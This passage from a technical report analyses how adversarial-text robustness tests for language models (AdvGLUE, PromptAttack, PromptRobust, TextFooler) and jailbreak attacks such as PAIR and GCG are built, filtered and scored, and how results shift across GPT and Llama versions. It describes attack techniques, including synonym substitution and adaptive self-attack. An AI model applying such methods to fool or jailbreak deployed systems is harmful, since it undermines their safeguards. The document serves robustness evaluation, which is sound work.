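The smiley is harder to judge. People often put one after a joke, so it could make the sarcasm about Enron clearer. A reader who has never heard of Enron might take the smiley as friendliness, but would probably have misread the original too. A tester could test this by showing the original to one group of people and the altered version to another. If the same share of each group answers "negative", the smiley didn't change the label.

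Six examples are too few to estimate an error rate. But Xu and colleagues presumably chose them to show the method at its best, which makes the "exhilarating" example more worrying. That example also fits the earlier suspicion that rewriting made film reviews more positive.

### Asking people for the label

The obvious alternative is to have people label the altered texts, as Wang and colleagues did with five votes per input for most of AdvGLUE. They measured agreement between annotators with Fleiss' kappa:

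$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P$ is the share of annotator pairs that agree, and $P_e$ is the share that would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no higher than expected by chance.

| Task | Unaltered inputs | Altered inputs, all | Altered inputs, kept after the vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| MNLI | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
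| RTE | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| QNLI | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| QQP | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.51 |

Qualified workers agreed well about ordinary QNLI questions but hardly at all about altered ones, so the alterations, rather than the task, must have caused most of the confusion. Wang and colleagues kept only inputs on which at least four of five annotators agreed, which guaranteed higher agreement on the kept items. Even then, the reported human accuracy of 85% on QNLI implies that only about a quarter of those items had a unanimous vote.

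The vote also measures how often the 15% limit on changed words fails to preserve the label. Of the word-level inputs that met the limit and had fooled all three surrogates, annotators gave 18% to 31% a different label, depending on the task, and failed to agree on a further 32% to 52%. PromptAttack's additional BERTScore requirement should remove some of these inputs, but as the deleted "not" shows, it can't be relied on to remove them all.

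Human checking is fairly inexpensive. At Wang and colleagues' pay rates, five votes on one altered input cost between about 20 cents and a dollar, depending on the task and on how one reads the rates. The clinic would pay more because it needs nurses to judge urgency. Suppose its sorter gets 450 of 500 messages right and an attack then changes 135 of those correct answers. Five votes on each of the 135 altered messages would be 675 judgements, or about 11 hours at a minute each. The nurses should also check some altered messages on which the sorter did not change its answer. If adding the word "not" changes the correct answer but the sorter ignores it, the clinic would otherwise miss the error.

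The wording of the question matters too. Morris and colleagues criticise studies that ask people how "similar" two texts are, because texts with different meanings can look similar when they differ by only a few words. They suggest asking whether the changes preserve the meaning instead. But a change can affect the meaning without affecting the label, or the reverse. Changing "bad movies" to "sad movies" alters the meaning but probably not the label. In a task that asks whether a passage is in modern or Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning and changes the label.

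The simplest way to score a classifier is therefore to ask people for the label. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) compares the label participants give an altered text with the label in the original dataset. This assumes that people would have given the original text the dataset's label, but the disagreements over unaltered GLUE inputs make that doubtful. Having participants label some originals as well would remove the need for the assumption.

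Zhu and colleagues left sentence-level attacks out of PromptRobust's human check, arguing that these attacks only add text to the end of an instruction. Wang and colleagues exempted AdvGLUE's distraction items for a similar reason. This argument is weak because added text can change how a reader interprets the words before it, as the smiley example shows.

### Synonym attacks under stricter checks

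Morris and colleagues had people rate texts altered by TextFooler and by GeneticAttack, a synonym attack that repeatedly combines and mutates its best attempts. Participants rated how much they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues required an average of at least 4, but TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70.

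One TextFooler edit turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's label changed from positive to negative, and few readers would disagree with the new label.

Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler stricter. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of at least 0.98 between the two sentences, and added a grammar checker. The average ratings on three sentiment datasets rose to 3.94–4.18. Across five datasets, the attack success rate against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. The stricter rule for replacement words caused most of the drop, and the grammar checker made little difference.

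This doesn't mean that about 80% of the original attacks were invalid, because a stricter filter also rejects valid adversarial examples, and some of the edits that people rated poorly will have left the label intact. The true ASR for synonym replacement lies between the two sets of figures, and finding it would require relabelling the examples.

*Elephant in the Room* (2020) combined automatic measures with human judgements and also found that most attacks fooled their targets but often produced unnatural text and did not properly preserve the label. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 65.5% of altered sentences were valid.

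People aren't necessarily better than programs at altering text. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), participants replaced words by hand while watching a classifier's response. They fooled it about half the time, less often than the best automatic attacks, and their texts were about as natural and grammatical as the machine-made ones. Much of the awkwardness in such texts may therefore come from having to swap single words. But the participants needed only 10.9 queries on average, while some automatic attacks need thousands.

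### Entailment models and language-model judges

Human checking is impractical when a test generates thousands of new inputs for every model. Many testers instead use another model as a gate that accepts or rejects each altered text. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) combines several gates in a test based on 100 school arithmetic problems. A generator altered each problem in up to seven ways, including paraphrases, typos, irrelevant sentences and conflicting instructions. One of the seven made the problem unanswerable by design, and the rest were supposed to keep the answer the same.

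The first check was that the altered problem still contained the numbers needed for the answer. For four kinds of alteration, a language model then classified the altered problem as entailing the original, contradicting it or doing neither, and only entailments passed. A language-model judge also checked that paraphrases and typos had kept the meaning, or that added sentences were irrelevant. Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 (79%) passed.

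An entailment gate can catch errors that word counts miss. "The chest pain has gone away" contradicts "The chest pain has not gone away", though they differ by only one word. But a gate that only requires the altered message to entail the original allows harmful additions. "I have chest pain, which my doctor says is a pulled muscle" entails "I have chest pain", although a nurse might classify the two messages differently. Requiring entailment in both directions would reject that addition, but also every harmless one, so a judge must still decide whether added text matters.

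The admission rate doesn't show how often the gates were wrong. Golsefid gives no error rate for them and recommends checking a sample against human annotations, but the test results allow a rough estimate. On a measure that gives heavier alterations more weight, OpenAI's o4-mini scored between 96.5% and 99% on the five kinds of alteration that neither added conflicting instructions nor made the problem unanswerable. If many of those alterations had changed the answer, a model that solved them correctly would not have matched the stored answers so often. The stored answer is therefore probably wrong in no more than about 4% of these tests. This estimate would be too low if o4-mini had memorised the original problems, which have been public since 2021, and repeated their answers even when an alteration had changed the correct one.

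This result may not carry over to other tasks. In arithmetic, a program can check that the numbers are intact, but no such check exists for the urgency of a patient's message. Published accuracy figures for automatic checks also tend to come from ordinary text. For example, Morris and colleagues report correlations with human ratings of 0.78 for the sentence-similarity model used in TextFooler and 0.87 for a version of BERT trained for the purpose, but these come from a standard benchmark whose sentence pairs were not chosen to fool a model.

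Using the target as its own judge can also hide the target's errors. If GPT-3.5 classifies "dizzzy" as praise, it may also judge that the typo changed the review's meaning and reject a valid adversarial example. The test would then overstate the target's robustness. A judge from a different developer reduces this risk, although adversarial examples that transfer between models may fool that judge too.

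### How a few bad inputs can dominate the score

Even an accurate filter can leave many invalid successes, because an attack selects for them. Suppose 1,000 altered inputs pass a filter, 5% of them have a new correct answer, and the model gives that new answer 90% of the time. Suppose the model also errs on 10% of the valid inputs. The tester would count 45 invalid successes and 95 valid ones, so about a third of the measured successes would be invalid.

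The problem gets worse as models improve. If a better model gets only 1% of the valid inputs wrong, the invalid successes stay at 45 and the valid ones fall to between nine and ten. The model would then have been right in more than 80% of the measured successes. An ASR of 5% on a strong model may therefore reflect the filter's errors more than the model's, so people need to check the successes before treating them as model failures.

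Searching over many edits makes it more likely that one of them will change the correct answer. PromptAttack increases this risk further because its explicit objective is to produce a text that should get a different label.

### Odd text from a hostile sender

Researchers also criticise adversarial text for being unnatural. Morris and colleagues ran a grammar checker on texts altered by TextFooler, and half had more detected errors than their originals. Participants who saw a mixture of real and altered film reviews could tell which was which 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

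Morris and colleagues treat grammar and an unsuspicious appearance as separate requirements, and whether they apply depends on the attack. A student trying to get a plagiarised paper past a checker needs it to read well. Someone distributing an illegal PDF can alter the text clumsily, because the people downloading it know it has been altered and don't mind. Similarly, a moderation filter has failed if it misses a threat because the sender replaced some letters with digits, however strange the message looks. Wang and colleagues accordingly kept typos and bad grammar in AdvGLUE wherever annotators still agreed on the label.

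This defence covers only text that people can still understand. One AdvGLUE++ item turns a sentence about Doctors Without Borders into "doctors without margin is an external tending governance", and a model's answer to that shows very little. The defence also does not cover a message whose meaning has changed. A patient who wants to be seen sooner could add an invented chest pain to a routine request. A sorter that then files the message as urgent has classified it correctly, and the clinic would need some other way to detect the lie.

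## Measuring attack success and comparing the protocols

Two attack success rates (ASRs) can differ for reasons that have little to do with robustness, even if every altered input keeps its correct answer. Several of these reasons affect the 2023 comparison by Xu and colleagues, who ran AdvGLUE, AdvGLUE++ and PromptAttack on the same models. The table gives the ASRs, in percent, averaged over the six GLUE test sets.

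| Test | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B | GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvGLUE | 37.58 | 40.76 | 25.51 |
| AdvGLUE++ | 9.77 | 10.36 | 6.64 |
| PromptAttack, ensemble | 50.82 | 63.20 | 42.54 |
| PromptAttack, ensemble with five examples | 40.08 | 61.80 | 48.34 |

On GPT-3.5, the ensemble with examples has nearly twice AdvGLUE's ASR and about seven times AdvGLUE++'s. Xu and colleagues attribute this to PromptAttack's ability to adapt to its target, and they recommend PromptAttack as an auditing tool. They also say it beats both fixed lists on every task, which is true for GPT-3.5 but not for Llama2-7B. On the matched part of MNLI, AdvGLUE succeeded against Llama2-7B 62.25% of the time and the ensemble with examples 52.91%.

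Which model is more robust also depends on the test. GPT-3.5 does better than Llama2-7B on three of the four tests, but worse under the ensemble with examples, where Llama2-7B spoiled many of its own candidates by copying the examples' format.

### One attempt or nine

AdvGLUE scores each altered input separately, so the target has one chance to fail on each. PromptAttack's ensemble shows the target nine candidates and counts the attack as successful if any works. The next table isolates the effect of the extra attempts on GPT-3.5. The PromptAttack columns are for attack prompts with examples, and all figures are percentages.

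| Test set | AdvGLUE | Best single instruction | Nine instructions, if independent | Nine instructions, as reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 | 33.04 | 48.87 | 90 | 75.23 |
| QQP | 14.76 | 15.46 | 60 | 39.61 |
| MNLI-m | 25.30 | 17.47 | 69 | 45.97 |
| MNLI-mm | 34.79 | 16.62 | 69 | 44.10 |
| RTE | 23.12 | 12.61 | 57 | 36.12 |
| QNLI | 22.03 | 18.46 | 66 | 49.00 |

If the instructions succeeded independently, the chance that an input withstands all nine would be the product of its chances of withstanding each. For SST-2 this gives

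$$1 - (0.969 \times 0.811 \times 0.945 \times 0.936 \times 0.938 \times 0.663 \times 0.743 \times 0.608 \times 0.511) \approx 0.90$$

On all six test sets, the reported ASR is well below what it would be if the attempts were independent. The attempts tend to fail on the same inputs, so each additional attempt succeeds on fewer new inputs than expected from its own ASR.

AdvGLUE has a higher ASR than any single PromptAttack instruction on four of the six test sets. No instruction averages more than 17% across all six, and the mean for the nine instructions is 12.5%, about half of AdvGLUE's 25.51%. PromptAttack's lead outside SST-2 therefore comes mostly from having nine attempts.

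Nine attempts may be realistic, since someone trying to get past a moderation filter will not stop after one. But AdvGLUE's single attempt also came from a long search, run on the surrogates instead of on GPT-3.5. Its items had already fooled three models before they were used to test GPT-3.5.

Testers could also allow several attempts per sentence on AdvGLUE, because many of its items are different alterations of the same sentence. A version of the development set released on AdvGLUE's website in March 2023 includes the original sentences and the attack used to produce each item. A tester could group the items by original sentence and count a success if any version fools the model.

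A tester who runs all nine PromptAttack candidates can likewise work out the ASR for fewer attempts without making more calls. If $s$ of the nine candidates fool the target on some input, the chance that $k$ candidates picked at random include at least one of them is

$$1 - \binom{9-s}{k} \Big/ \binom{9}{k}$$

Averaging this over the inputs the model first answered correctly gives the expected ASR for $k$ attempts. With three successful candidates out of nine, for example, one random attempt succeeds 33% of the time, and at least one of three attempts succeeds 76% of the time. A graph of the ASR for every $k$ from one to nine would let readers compare the method with others that allow fewer attempts.

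Unequal numbers of attempts also distort comparisons in jailbreak research. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) lists mixing single-trial and many-trial results among the field's common problems. PAIR, which uses one language model to write jailbreaks for another, needs up to 60 replies from the target for each harmful request, while GCG, a white-box attack that searches for a string to add to the request, runs the target 256,000 times with its default settings.

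### What happens to rejected inputs

Xu and colleagues filtered the three tests differently. They left AdvGLUE alone because its makers had already filtered it, applied only the 15% limit on changed words to AdvGLUE++, and applied the full fidelity filter to PromptAttack's candidates. The effect of this filtering on GPT-3.5's average ASR was very uneven.

| Test | ASR without filter (%) | ASR with filter (%) | Filtered as a share of unfiltered |
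| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvGLUE++ | 39.23 | 6.64 | 17% |
| PromptAttack, ensemble | 59.90 | 42.54 | 71% |
| PromptAttack, ensemble with examples | 59.15 | 48.34 | 82% |

The filter removed about five of every six AdvGLUE++ successes. Each rejected item counts as a failed attack, whereas AdvGLUE deleted the items it rejected, so they aren't counted.

Suppose an attack produces 100 altered inputs, of which 40 fool the model, and a filter rejects 80 of the 100, including 32 of the successful ones. If rejected inputs count as failures, the ASR is 8 out of 100, or 8%. If the tester excludes them, it is 8 out of 20, or 40%. The 8% measures how often the attack produces an input that both passes the filter and fools the model, while the 40% measures how often the model fails on the altered inputs that pass.

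AdvGLUE++'s 6.64% is the first kind of figure and AdvGLUE's 25.51% is the second, so their ratio is weak evidence of which list has the more effective examples. Converting one into the other would require the share of AdvGLUE++ items that passed the filter, which the paper doesn't report. If the filter had rejected successful and unsuccessful items at equal rates, AdvGLUE++ would score about 39% when measured AdvGLUE's way. The true figure is probably lower, because heavier edits are more likely both to fool a model and to exceed the limit.

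Wang and colleagues also reported attack success on AdvGLUE with rejected attacks kept in the denominator. Averaged over the automatic attacks, this "curated ASR" ranges from 2.0% on QQP to 6.9% on RTE. These rates are for the surrogate models, not GPT-3.5, and reflect a stricter filter that included the human vote. Still, they are close to the AdvGLUE++ result that looks weak in the 2023 comparison.

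The formula in the PromptAttack paper is the better choice for computing an ASR. The formula that Wang and colleagues print divides by zero whenever the model gets an original input wrong, presumably because of a typesetting mistake.

Xu and colleagues also compared the tests under one shared filter, gradually raising the required BERTScore and removing the word limit. On QNLI with a threshold of 0.95, PromptAttack's ASR was almost 48%, while AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ were both below 10%. This comparison is fairer, but it still favours PromptAttack because the ensemble keeps the successful candidate with the highest BERTScore. AdvGLUE's QNLI items have an average BERTScore of 0.928, so at a threshold of 0.95 many of them count as failed attacks whatever the model answered.

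A loose filter can reverse the ranking. On RTE, AdvGLUE++ had the higher ASR once the threshold fell to 0.85 or below. With no filter it reached 51.78%, compared with about 43% to 44% for the two ensembles, even though it had one attempt and they had nine. Xu and colleagues dismiss these results because text that scores so low on the filter has changed too much, and the garbled RTE items they print support this. Still, the ranking depends on the tester's choice of threshold, and the right threshold can only be determined from human labels.

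### Which AdvGLUE items did GPT-3.5 see?

The PromptAttack paper says its researchers downloaded AdvGLUE from the official GitHub page, but it doesn't name the split. The public development set is more likely, because computing an ASR requires the original sentences, and that set had been available with them since March 2023, seven months before the paper appeared. However, AdvGLUE's website also links to a test dataset that comes with GLUE's unaltered development set, though the same page still describes the test set as hidden. The published percentages don't help identify the split because each is an average over several task descriptions.

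The test set is almost seven times as large as the development set overall. If GPT-3.5's ASR of 23.12% on RTE was measured on the development set's 81 RTE items, its margin of error is at least nine percentage points either way. With the test set's 304 RTE items, it would be about five.

PromptAttack's ASR on RTE was 13 points higher than AdvGLUE's, a gap that sampling error in the AdvGLUE figure alone is unlikely to explain. Sampling error could easily explain smaller gaps, such as the three-point difference between the two Llama2 models on AdvGLUE.

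The paper also does not state whether its ASR excludes the human-written items. These have no originals, so they do not belong in an ASR that counts only inputs the model first answered correctly. They were among the hardest items for the models of 2021, so including them could have raised AdvGLUE's score.

### The same items under different task descriptions

When the test items are fixed, the tester has to write a task description, which can change the attack success rate (ASR). On the same QNLI items, AdvGLUE's ASR against Llama2-7B was 7.21% with a plain description and 58.03% when the description included three solved examples.

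The task description also affects which test looks stronger. The table gives ASRs against Llama2-7B, in percent.

| Test | QNLI, plain | QNLI, solved examples | MNLI-m, plain | MNLI-m, solved examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvGLUE | 7.21 | 58.03 | 35.44 | 90.28 |
| PromptAttack, ensemble | 5.23 | 87.77 | 51.76 | 78.58 |

When the prompt includes solved examples, PromptAttack's attack success rate is 30 points higher than AdvGLUE's on QNLI but 12 points lower on MNLI. When the prompt only describes the task, AdvGLUE's rate is slightly higher on QNLI and PromptAttack's is much higher on MNLI.

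Comparisons between models are just as sensitive to the task description. GPT-3.5's ASR on AdvGLUE's QNLI items stayed between 17.55% and 24.16% for all four kinds of description. Llama2-7B looks far more robust than GPT-3.5 when the description is plain, but far less robust when it includes solved examples. Xu and colleagues report a standard deviation of 25.65 points for Llama2-7B on these items, but this measures the spread between task descriptions, not the uncertainty from the limited number of items.

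An operator such as the clinic should run the test with the exact task description its sorter will use, because an average over descriptions it will never send is not useful to it.

Technical settings can also affect the ASR. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B, varying three settings within the range a careful researcher might choose: the template that marks where the user's text begins and ends, the rule for which characters the attack may use, and the numerical precision of the model's weights. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85%. Leaving out the system message, a general instruction that comes before the user's text, lowered it to 47%. In a separate experiment with Llama2-7B, mishandling one kind of space character reduced the ASR by 28%.

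GCG needs gradients, so it may be more sensitive to such details than an attack through an ordinary interface. But a tester with black-box access usually can't see the template or the precision, because the provider chooses them. So two laboratories testing what they believe is the same model could get different results and be unable to find out why.

### How precise is an attack success rate?

An ASR is a proportion, so its 95% margin of error is roughly

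$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the ASR and $n$ is the number of inputs the model first answered correctly. For an ASR of 25% on 300 inputs, the margin is $1.96\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75/300}$, or about 4.9 percentage points. The interval runs from about 20% to 30%.

Since $n$ excludes inputs that the model got wrong before the alteration, a test set of 300 leaves only 240 inputs at 80% accuracy, and the margin of error grows to 5.5 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many inputs. To measure an ASR of 25% to within two points, a tester needs about 1,800 correctly answered originals, more than the AdvGLUE development set provides.

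Beyer and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method that also works for very small counts. In their example, 75 successes in 150 attempts give an interval from 41.7% to 58.3%. The exact method matters most for models that rarely fail. If an attack succeeds on none of 300 inputs, the formula above wrongly gives a margin of zero. The Clopper–Pearson interval extends up to 1.2%, so the true ASR could still exceed 1%.

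Jailbreak datasets typically have only 100 to 500 prompts, and Beyer and colleagues cite papers that used as few as 40 or 50. With 50 prompts and an attack success rate of 25%, the margin of error is 12 percentage points. Beyer and colleagues calculate that some key results from a leading AI laboratory would have been statistically inconclusive on public datasets alone. Few papers report any measure of uncertainty.

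The simple formula also assumes that the inputs are independent, but AdvGLUE's are not, because several items can come from one original sentence. Suppose 300 items come from 100 originals, three from each, and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.5. The set then carries about as much information as 150 independent items, so the margin of error for an ASR of 25% is nearly seven percentage points instead of five. For the same reason, running the same inputs under four task descriptions doesn't quadruple the effective sample size.

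All these intervals describe uncertainty about similar inputs from the same source. Beyer and colleagues point out that real users write prompts that don't resemble those in the benchmark, and no margin of error accounts for that difference.

### Comparing two models on the same inputs

The difference between two ASRs is less certain than either ASR alone. Suppose two models each answer 300 original inputs correctly, and altering those inputs makes model A answer 75 wrong (25%) and model B 60 (20%). If the models had faced different inputs, the margin of error on the five-point difference would be about 6.7 points, too wide to tell which model is more robust.

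If both models faced the same 300 altered inputs, the tester can do better by looking only at the inputs where the results differ. Say 50 inputs fooled both models, 25 fooled only A and 10 fooled only B. With $b = 25$, $c = 10$ and $n = 300$, the margin is

$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} \approx 0.038$$

The difference of five points now exceeds its margin of 3.8, so the tester can conclude that B did better on this kind of input. Most of the uncertainty in the first calculation came from the chance that one set was harder than the other, and using the same inputs for both removes that chance.

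The calculation needs originals that both models answered correctly, but published ASRs usually divide by a different group of originals for each model. A more accurate model answers some difficult inputs correctly before the attack, and these may be the easiest to flip. Its ASR can therefore be higher even if it does at least as well on every original that both models answered correctly. Robust accuracy avoids this problem because its denominator is the same for every model.

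Researchers also need to use the same inputs. Beyer and colleagues found that many papers select a subset of a public dataset without explaining how. This saves those researchers money but costs everyone else more, because a fair comparison then requires rerunning all the earlier methods on the new subset. Beyer and colleagues recommend using full datasets or, if that is too expensive, a subset that the dataset's makers have defined in advance.

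A comparison of two attacks should likewise use the same target, original inputs, number of attempts and treatment of rejected text. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, only the target is the same. PromptAttack, as they used it, found failures on a larger share of inputs than either fixed list did, but this does not show that text written by GPT-3.5 is better at fooling GPT-3.5 than text from other sources.

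### The case for adaptive tests

The main argument for adaptive tests is that examples borrowed from attacks on other models miss weaknesses. Xu and colleagues argue that examples made against BERT or small open models are unlikely to measure GPT-3.5's robustness properly, because they weren't chosen for GPT-3.5. The best support comes from Zhu and colleagues' altered instructions, which were much less effective against other models than against the one they were made for. This flaw is serious in safety-critical use, because a test that misses failures makes a model look safer than it is.

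PromptAttack's own results support the argument less clearly. Candidates written by Llama2-7B, a weaker model, fooled GPT-3.5 almost as often as candidates GPT-3.5 wrote itself. The plain ensemble beats AdvGLUE by 17 points when GPT-3.5 writes the candidates and by about 13 when Llama2-7B does. Most of the benefit seems to come from trying nine new edits on the target and keeping any that work, with little added by having the target write them.

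An adaptive test can also miss weaknesses if its search makes poor use of the target's responses. For example, PromptAttack had near-zero ASRs on GPT-4o, although a method with feedback fooled the same model on about half of the inputs or more.

### The case for fixed sets

Wang and colleagues built AdvGLUE because researchers were testing their robustness methods on different material. Some used human-written examples and others ran automatic attacks, so nobody could tell whether one method was better or had faced an easier test. Because AdvGLUE gives every model the same fixed list of inputs, a difference between two models can't come from the inputs. Its report also breaks down each model's accuracy by type of attack, so a developer can see which kind of edit, such as typos or paraphrases, a new version handles worse.

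The inputs in an adaptive test vary between models, but the procedure can be kept the same. If the same program searches for failures in two models with the same query budget, the results show how well each model withstands that particular attacker. Self-attack doesn't allow this comparison because the attacker changes with the target. Using one model to write the candidates for every target would keep the attacker constant.

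The choice of protocol depends on the decision the tester has to make. A clinic choosing between two models could run a fixed list of altered messages on both, check the labels by hand and compare the results input by input. Once it has chosen a model, it needs to know how that model can fail, and an adaptive search is more likely to reveal this. The clinic can then add the failures to the fixed list for testing later versions, although the list will be harder for the model that produced them than for any other.

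The table sets out the protocols side by side. "Text" means that the tester needs only the model's written answer.

| Protocol | Access to the target | Adapts to the target | Label check | Attempts | Cost | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvGLUE | Text | No | Vote by five people on 65% of the test items | 1 per item | 1 call per item | How often does the model fail on items that were hard for models of BERT's generation? |
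| AdvGLUE++ | Text | No | None reported | 1 per item | 1 call per item | How often does it fail on edits that fooled three open chatbots in 2023? |
| PromptAttack ensemble | Text | Only in choosing among finished candidates | Word count and BERTScore | 9 per input | 19 calls per input | How often does at least one of nine edits by the model itself fool it? |
| PromptRobust | Text | Yes, but not for GPT-4 | Five people judged a sample of 100 instructions | About 100 per altered instruction | About 20,000 calls per altered instruction with 200 samples | How much does performance fall under a damaging change to the task description? |
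| TextFooler | Probabilities | At every step | Similarity of words and sentences | Dozens per input | 60 to 86 calls per input on BERT | Can a search guided by probabilities find synonyms that change the answer? |
| Stated-confidence search | Text with a confidence rating | At every step | Edits limited to synonyms | Dozens per input | 11 to 43 queries per success on small chat models | Can a similar search succeed when the interface hides probabilities? |

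## How results change across model versions

Developers have replaced most of the models described so far. Jindong Wang, Xixu Hu and colleagues released *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, an early test of the chatbot on AdvGLUE, in February 2023. Xu and colleagues used a version of GPT-3.5 from March 2023. A clinic can learn little from either result about a model it can buy today, unless robustness carries over from one version to the next.

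### The same altered inputs on successive versions

*Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023) tested successive versions of the same models on the same altered inputs. The expanded journal version (2026) covers ten versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, dated June 2023 to November 2024. It also covers three generations of Llama and four of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models.

The prompts have up to three parts: a task description, three solved examples and the question. Each part can be ordinary or altered, which gives four combinations without solved examples and eight with them. The altered descriptions come from PromptRobust and the altered questions from AdvGLUE. One altered description ends with the string "5yWbBXztUY", and one altered question has "jovial" in place of "happy". Every model version was therefore tested on a fixed list of alterations that earlier researchers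 had made to attack other models.

Like PromptRobust, Liu and colleagues report the performance drop rate (PDR), the share of a model's original score that it loses. The table shows the average of their figures across SST-2, QQP, MNLI and QNLI, for prompts without solved examples.

| Version | Description altered | Question altered | Both altered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
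| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4, April 2024 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

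GPT-4 was more robust than GPT-3.5, but updates within each family did not reliably improve robustness. GPT-3.5 got much worse and then recovered. With both parts altered, GPT-4's losses grew with every version and more than doubled in ten months, while GPT-4o's stayed flat. The open models did not improve steadily either. Among Qwen models with about 32 billion parameters, newer versions had a higher PDR than their predecessors in 11 of 15 comparisons.

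Even GPT-3.5's recovery is uncertain. For altered descriptions on SST-2, the paper's text reports that the January 2024 version fell from 74.2% to 43.0%, a PDR of 0.42, but its table lists 0.26. If 0.42 is right, that version's average in the first column would be 0.18, slightly worse than the June version's.

The averages leave out RTE because its figures look wrong. With solved examples in the prompt, all seven versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have a PDR of 0.197 for altered questions. Models of different ability are unlikely to match to three decimal places unless each gave every pair the same label, in which case the score would depend only on how often that label is correct in the two sets. The answer format may be the cause, because Liu and colleagues limited each answer to a single token and note that Llama's tokenizer splits the label "not_entailment" into five.

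### When the drop hides the damage

The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 classified only 18.9% of ordinary SST-2 reviews correctly, compared with 87.4% for the June version. Random guessing would get about half right. Liu and colleagues read the replies and found that the November version often ignored the requested answer format. The clinic's software couldn't use such replies, so this would be a real failure for the clinic, though a clearer prompt might fix it.

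The PDR can also change little when accuracy falls sharply. With solved examples and an altered description, GPT-4's accuracy on MNLI fell from 87.7% in the June 2023 version to 65.2% in the April 2024 version. Its PDR rose only from −0.01 to 0.05, because accuracy with the ordinary description also fell, from 87.1% to 68.5%. Comparisons between versions should therefore start with accuracy on altered inputs and then consider the drop.

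Some regressions appeared only when a particular part of the prompt was altered. On QNLI, altering the solved examples did not reduce the accuracy of the June 2023 version of GPT-4, but it reduced the accuracy of each of the two 2024 versions by more than a fifth. An operator who had tested only altered questions would have missed this regression.

The figures are better for comparing versions than for measuring the effect of altering a question. The unaltered questions appear to come from GLUE in general, not from the originals of the AdvGLUE items, so the two sets may differ in difficulty. GPT-4 did up to 8% better on AdvGLUE's MNLI items than on ordinary MNLI items, and the alterations are unlikely to explain that improvement.

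### Updates behind an unchanged name

A developer can change a model without changing the name that customers use. From late January 2024, Liu and colleagues ran the classification tests every week on "gpt-3.5-turbo" and "gpt-4", which do not specify a dated version. On 16 February, OpenAI switched "gpt-3.5-turbo" from the June 2023 version to the January 2024 one. That week, when prompts contained no solved examples, accuracy on ordinary inputs fell noticeably for SST-2, MNLI and QNLI but rose for QQP. Results were steadier when prompts included solved examples. GPT-4's scores barely changed over the same period.

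The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 was the worst of the three at classifying text but the best at resisting jailbreaks. Liu and colleagues suspected that training it to refuse harmful requests had harmed its other abilities. They couldn't retrain GPT-3.5, so they tested this by fine-tuning a Qwen2 model with 7 billion parameters on about 20,000 safety examples. The share of harmful requests it refused under one jailbreak method, PAIR, rose from 17% to 86%, but its accuracy on SST-2 fell from 84% to 52%, close to guessing.

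This shows that safety training can damage classification, but not that it did so at OpenAI. The model scored 2% on RTE before the extra training and 17% after, both far below chance on a two-label task, so problems with the answer format probably affected these scores too.

### Typing errors on GPT-4o and GPT-5.4

Many newer models can generate a long stretch of working before they answer, and some let the customer set how much. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested whether this extended reasoning protects OpenAI's GPT-5.4 against typing errors. (Jiaqian Zhu, the lead author, is not the Zhu who led PromptRobust.)

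They put one random typo in 10% of the words. In one condition they replaced a character with a neighbouring key, as in "expkains", and in the other they swapped two adjacent letters, as in "meltde". Because the typos were random rather than chosen to do the most damage, the results are closer to ordinary use than to an attack. They used 100 questions from each of four datasets: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), PIQA (everyday physical knowledge), HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) and GSM8K (school arithmetic). The table gives average accuracy in percent.

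| Model | No typos | Neighbouring keys | Swapped letters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning set to high | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |

The newer model is hardly more robust than GPT-4o, and it did worse with reasoning on. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage, but the evidence is thin. Neighbouring-key typos lowered scores by about 5.5 percentage points more with reasoning on, though the margin of error on that difference would be about seven points if all the answers were independent. The true margin is probably smaller, because the altered questions are versions of the same originals. The effect also varied by task. With reasoning on, the loss from these typos rose from 6 to 23 points on HellaSwag but fell from 16 to 8 on PIQA.

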